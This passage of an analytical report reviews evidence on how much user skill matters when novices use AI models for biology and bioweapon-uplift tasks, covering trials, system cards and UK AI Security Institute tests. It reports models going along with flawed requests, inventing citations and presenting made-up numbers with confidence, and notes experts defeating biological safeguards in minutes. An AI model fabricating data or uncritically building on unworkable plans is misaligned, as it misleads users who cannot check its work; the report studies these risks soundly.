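More practice could also make people accept wrong answers too easily. Training doesn't reliably prevent this, even among people who know the subject. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into those suggestions. About 70% of the 44 doctors consulted the model, and those given the flawed advice had significantly lower scores, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it's unclear whether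 the course made the participants more or less careful. A biology novice is much less able than a doctor to notice that kind of error.

Polished output may also make people less critical. Anthropic (2026) studied 9,830 conversations from January 2026 for its AI Fluency Index. When Claude produced something like a document or a program, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations, but they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Some may have tested the program or checked the document outside the conversation.

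The index also found that people built on or refined earlier replies in 86% of conversations. But it included only conversations with several exchanges, so it can't show how often people stop after one reply.

Neither study followed people over time, so there is little direct evidence that trust grows too high with use. Trust fell in both the Active Site trial and the university security contest. The contestants still handed more of their work to the AI, so declining trust may do little to protect people from wrong answers.

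### How far this applies to a biology novice

The law exam is most relevant to RAND's exercise, whose teams got only a two-page introduction to their models. OpenAI gave its participants a full training session, and Active Site gave its participants four hours of training. Both were much more than Chen and Bao's ten minutes, so participants in those trials had probably already made the easiest gains. More training might still have helped them, but the law exam result can't show by how much.

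Neither OpenAI nor Active Site found a clear link between earlier chatbot use and better results, but their findings don't rule out a benefit as small as the one in Anthropic's data. A trial would need about 2,400 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 54%.

The type of task also affects how much people can learn from practice. A programmer can run a piece of code, find out within seconds whether the chatbot was right, and so learn both how to ask and when to doubt the answer. Feedback in a laboratory is often too slow and unclear to teach either. Habits such as giving full context and sending photographs should carry over from other uses of chatbots, but years of asking for help with essays would be much less helpful for recognising a cloning plan that can't work.

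## Whether newer models and interfaces need less skill from the user

People can also get better results without learning anything if the chatbot does part of the work for them. AI products can now search the web, read photographs and work through long tasks without help, while early participants mostly had to do these things themselves. In biology, these features seem to have replaced much of the persistence a user once needed and some of the skill in wording questions, but much less of the knowledge needed to spot a bad answer.

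### Asking for what the user left out

When a chatbot asks questions, users need to know the answers but not which details matter. This probably explains why the chatbots that interviewed people in Google's SymptomAI study were more accurate than the ordinary chatbot.

A biology novice's question may also rest on a mistaken assumption. In that case, asking for more detail helps only if the model also points out the mistake. Anthropic asked ten biologists with PhDs to write attack scenarios using Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Graders found cases where the model had developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. In June, outside testers of its successor, Claude Mythos 5, told Anthropic that the model often noticed a scientific flaw in a request but carried on anyway.

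There were signs of improvement by September. Anthropic's STEM fellows, who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 as non-experts, said it pushed back on weak ideas and helped them separate good options from bad ones. Expert reviewers were less impressed because the model gave them optimistic plans. It readily revised these plans when the experts challenged them, but a novice may not know that a plan needs to be challenged.

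### Guessing what a vague request means

The UK AI Security Institute tested how much detail models need to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in laboratories. In the easy version of one task, the researchers gave the model the database entries to look up. The hard version described the goal in general terms, and the model had to work out which sequences it needed and where to find them. By late 2025, models could also do the hard version. Users therefore no longer needed to know the technical names. Not knowing them had been a serious obstacle to writing a good prompt.

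But the models still struggled to design a whole plasmid, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. Someone without the vocabulary to ask for the right pieces would probably not notice that mistake either. Errors in choosing and joining DNA also ruined many of the cloning plans in the Active Site trial.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poor prompts much better than the models in that trial did, which is still the most direct evidence that wording now matters less. Some of the novices' prompts would therefore probably hurt their results less today.

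User skill still matters, though. Anthropic's fellows needed subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful information from Mythos 5.1. Of the three chemistry experts who tested that model, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it zero out of four. The experts developed their own scenarios, so prompting alone may not explain the difference.

Anthropic wrote more bluntly in its system card for Mythos 5 (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests) that getting the best scientific work out of a model still took substantial knowledge of both science and LLMs, often with repeated attempts. Capabilities "rapidly diminished" when users steered the model badly. This was the company's general experience rather than a measured effect, but it had run more of these tests than almost anyone.

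Testers also found that Mythos 5 gave different estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions, so a user could get a better or worse number by luck. In open-ended design work, by contrast, Mythos 5.1 kept producing the same design however people prompted it. Its results depended less on the user's wording, but only because better prompts didn't produce better ideas.

### Searching, checking and remembering

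A chatbot that can search the web may look up a fact that the user didn't think to verify. Reviewers who had tested earlier Claude models thought Mythos 5 cited sources more accurately, although it still invented some citations and data. Chemistry testers found that it presented numbers with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them from other values or made them up. They could tell the difference only by working the numbers out again, which most novices can't do.

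Memory should help beginners, who may mention on Monday that a piece of equipment is missing and not think to say so again on Thursday. Testers in both biology and chemistry reported that Mythos 5 tended to lose track of such conditions over long sessions. Anthropic expects better software around the model and better prompting to fix much of this, along with the invented citations. Only the software would help users regardless of skill, since better prompting would again favour practised users.

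### Photographs instead of descriptions

Photographs let people ask about things they can't name. The UK AI Security Institute's photo questions cover problems such as finding colonies in a dish, dealing with contamination or reading test equipment. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three sets of questions, and models overtook them in mid-2025. Until shortly before then, the models' answers had been far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory.

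The Active Site trial began that June, at about the time when sending a chatbot photographs was becoming worthwhile. This may be one reason why participants who uploaded more images did no better. In a repeat of the trial now, participants who never uploaded an image might be at a greater disadvantage. Users still have to think of taking a picture, unless the chatbot asks for one.

The Los Alamos volunteers found voice and video distracting and went back to typing, so better image reading doesn't guarantee a usable interface.

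### Carrying a task through as an agent

An agent moves from one step to the next without waiting for another message from the user. When a search fails or a program crashes, it can try something else. This replaces the follow-up questions and persistence that early participants often lacked.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of agents, the best models in late 2023 completed under 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed more than 40%. Some of that improvement came from better models, but the institute also tested changing only the software around a model. Better tools and instructions raised the model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also needed about 13% as much text as the ordinary one to reach a 25% success rate.

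Such software may be becoming less important. On a public test of software engineering, the best agent set-ups led a minimal set-up by almost 40% in late 2024, but the gap has since narrowed. The institute couldn't tell whether models now needed less help or the test had become too easy.

The system card for Mythos Preview has the most informative comparison for biology. Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefence, 16 hours each to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic also had the model do the task by itself five times as an agent, to see whether this would close the elicitation gaps it had seen in earlier trials with people.

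| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

Switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview reduced critical failures by 2.3, and having the model work without a person reduced them by only another 0.3. Users therefore did little to limit the model's performance on this task. All five agent runs scored at or above the middle of the range for people using the same model. But the best biologist's protocol had two critical failures and the best agent run had three, so a good user could still improve the result.

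These groups are small, and one comparison in the table shows the risk of reading too much into them. Biologists with the newer Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had one day less in which to spread their 16 hours, and the two groups were different people, so conditions or chance can evidently shift the average by a whole error.

The participants were also biologists, who would be expected to use a biology assistant well. A novice typing their own questions might fall much further behind the agent. But a novice who could hand the whole task to the agent, with instructions as clear as Anthropic's, should get a protocol about as good, because the agent's work doesn't depend on what the novice knows. For written work, this could make much of the early participants' trouble irrelevant. The agent still wouldn't have given them a working protocol, since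 every run contained at least three errors, each enough to ruin the procedure.

### Almost five times the odds

Novices have also done well on written protocols with recent models. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Protocols counted as feasible if they scored at least five out of ten, since anything lower lacked an essential component.

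Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which misreads the odds ratio. The institute gave the ratio without the two success rates behind it, so the actual increase in likelihood is unknown. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% succeeded with a model, which is 3.4 times the rate. If 40% had succeeded without a model, about 76% would have succeeded with one, which is less than twice the rate.

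The institute tested selected AI-generated protocols at the bench to make sure its scoring matched what would work in practice. Transformer also wrote that the institute had tested the capability in a real laboratory, but the institute did not report that the non-experts had carried out their own protocols. The 4.7 figure is therefore about writing protocols, and the hands-on evidence for novices comes from separate internal studies.

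The institute described these participants only as non-experts and did not report their practice with chatbots or any training. It has been studying how the way people use models affects their success in the laboratory, and it plans to publish more of that work, which could be more useful than another headline ratio.

### The trial with 527 planners

In Amazon's July 2026 trial, by contrast, Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology. The 527 participants worked alone. To recruit them, the researchers invited more than 7,000 people, mainly through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and staff checked each person's coursework and experience by hand.

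Participants had six hours to write a plan, and some returned for a four-hour session to revise it with the model. They got a sample plan that showed how much detail to give. Each facilitator checked in on about 5 to 15 participants and fixed technical problems, but the paper describes no training in prompting.

The researchers logged 6,829 conversations containing 27,766 prompts and replies, an average of about two prompts and two replies each. The short conversations suggest the old habit of asking few follow-ups, although people may have opened a new chat for each part of the plan. Participants with the model sent it roughly 40 prompts each, or about eight an hour, slightly more than in the Active Site trial. Gupta and colleagues did not analyse how people worded their questions or whether they accepted the answers, so researchers could still learn a lot from the logs.

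The same model, used in the same way, produced material uplift in radiological planning. The participants in that area had taken different courses, but the researchers had recruited them through the same channels and tried to balance their experience with LLMs. If clumsy use of chatbots were the main obstacle, it should have held back both groups. Experts also judged the model's instruction to be expert-level less often in biology (19%) than in the radiological area (68%). This suggests that the model was weaker in biology, although the quality of its instruction also depends on what people asked.

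The revision sessions are harder to interpret because everyone who came back had the model. No group spent the extra four hours revising with only the internet, so any improvement could have come from the additional time. In biology, even the extra time and the model together did not produce a gain that met the trial's standard.

### From Claude Opus 4 to the newest models

Anthropic has published a series of uplift results, but the trials changed so much between models that the results don't form a trend. In the 2025 trials of the Claude 4 models, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues list scores of 2.53 times the internet group's with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic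 hired through SepalAI and Mercor. Those firms supply contractors for AI development, so the participants may well have been experienced chatbot users.

Anthropic presented these results as an update to RAND's 2023 finding and noted that models had become much better since then. But Anthropic also gave its participants a version of Claude without safeguards, while RAND's teams with LLM A spent much of their time getting refusals. Anthropic's account doesn't cover training or how participants used the model, so it can't show how much of the change came from better answers, fewer refusals or more skilled people.

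Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported the next published figure, a 1.97-fold improvement among experts writing a virology protocol. Experts have less room to improve, so the drop from 2.53 to 1.97 is not evidence that the newer model was less helpful.

By June 2026, Anthropic had begun pairing biologists with LLM experts, so that the biologists did not need to be skilled with chatbots themselves. In a test of Mythos 5, it asked six such pairs to design a way to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without a specialist beat every pair with one. Independent graders estimated that the work, which took each pair 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

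With six teams, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. In September, when Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing technical details the model had missed, such as a trade-off in combining several resistance genes.

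These exercises suggest that a recent model and a skilled operator can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, at least for someone with a PhD in a related field. Every team had a skilled operator, so the exercises don't show whether one is still needed.

The models released since show little sign of a sudden change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's biology results as only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that testers found these November models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. Clearer answers could help novices in particular, but testers' impressions don't establish that they do.

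### Why better results don't prove a better interface

Models became much better at answering biology questions while their interfaces were improving. On the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended biology questions, PhD-level experts scored 38%. The best models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022 (roughly 23%) and up to 60% above them by 2025 (up to roughly 61%). No novices took part in those tests, so easier prompting did not cause the improvement. A participant who asked the same poorly worded question in both years could have got a wrong answer in 2022 and a right one in 2025.

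The uplift ratios of the two Claude 4 models differed by about half, although participants presumably used both through much the same interface. The groups were small, so the difference could be partly chance, but if the interfaces had differed, a change of this size might have looked like the effect of a better product.

The best opportunity to separate the effect of a model's knowledge from that of its ease of use may have come in 2026. On a virology test with images, Mythos Preview scored 0.57, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so this part of their knowledge hardly changed. If novices had done much better with Mythos 5.1 than with Mythos Preview, the cause would probably have been something other than virology knowledge. But Anthropic did not repeat the protocol trial with the later models, and the exercises it ran instead used different people and tasks.

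Researchers could better determine whether newer models and interfaces need less skill from the user by giving similar novices the same model either as a plain chat window or as an agent that asks questions and uses tools. They could also test a 2025 model in 2026 software. Either experiment would cost far less than a new laboratory trial if it used a written task.

The answer also matters for how companies rate their models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic's judgement on novel chemical and biological weapons rests mostly on tests in which people use the model. If those people use it badly, the model will look less capable than it would with more skilled users. An interface that requires less skill would then rightly make the same model look more dangerous.

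### What the tool can't take over

A chatbot can't do the physical lab work. Better planning may only bring more novices to the stage where they fail for lack of manual skill, as may have happened to some Active Site participants who had sound cloning plans.

Giving novices the right amount of detail is also difficult. At Los Alamos, participants complained that long answers slowed them down. Mythos 5 usually wrote shorter answers than Claude Opus 4.7, but it scored 0.77 on one long virology task where the older model scored 0.82. Anthropic attributed such drops to skipped sub-steps that the graders were looking for, rather than to the model being less capable. A beginner may need those sub-steps, even if an expert could fill them in from experience.

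For someone seeking dangerous help, public products may even have become harder to use. Most of Anthropic's human tests used versions without the usual safeguards. When ordinary users make advanced biology requests to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, filters send many of them to a less capable model. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, and its experts took 10 minutes to defeat the biological safeguards on one and more than seven hours on the other. Models that anyone can download are much harder to protect, so the difficulty depends on which model a person chooses.

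Delegation also makes errors harder to notice. Testers of Mythos Preview tended to find it most helpful on subjects they knew least about, but one warned that people are also worst at recognising mistakes in those subjects. Anthropic observed that users of Mythos 5.1 who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Someone who works through a plan one question at a time may notice when two answers conflict, but a novice who gets a finished protocol from an agent may not discover a mistake until the experiment fails.
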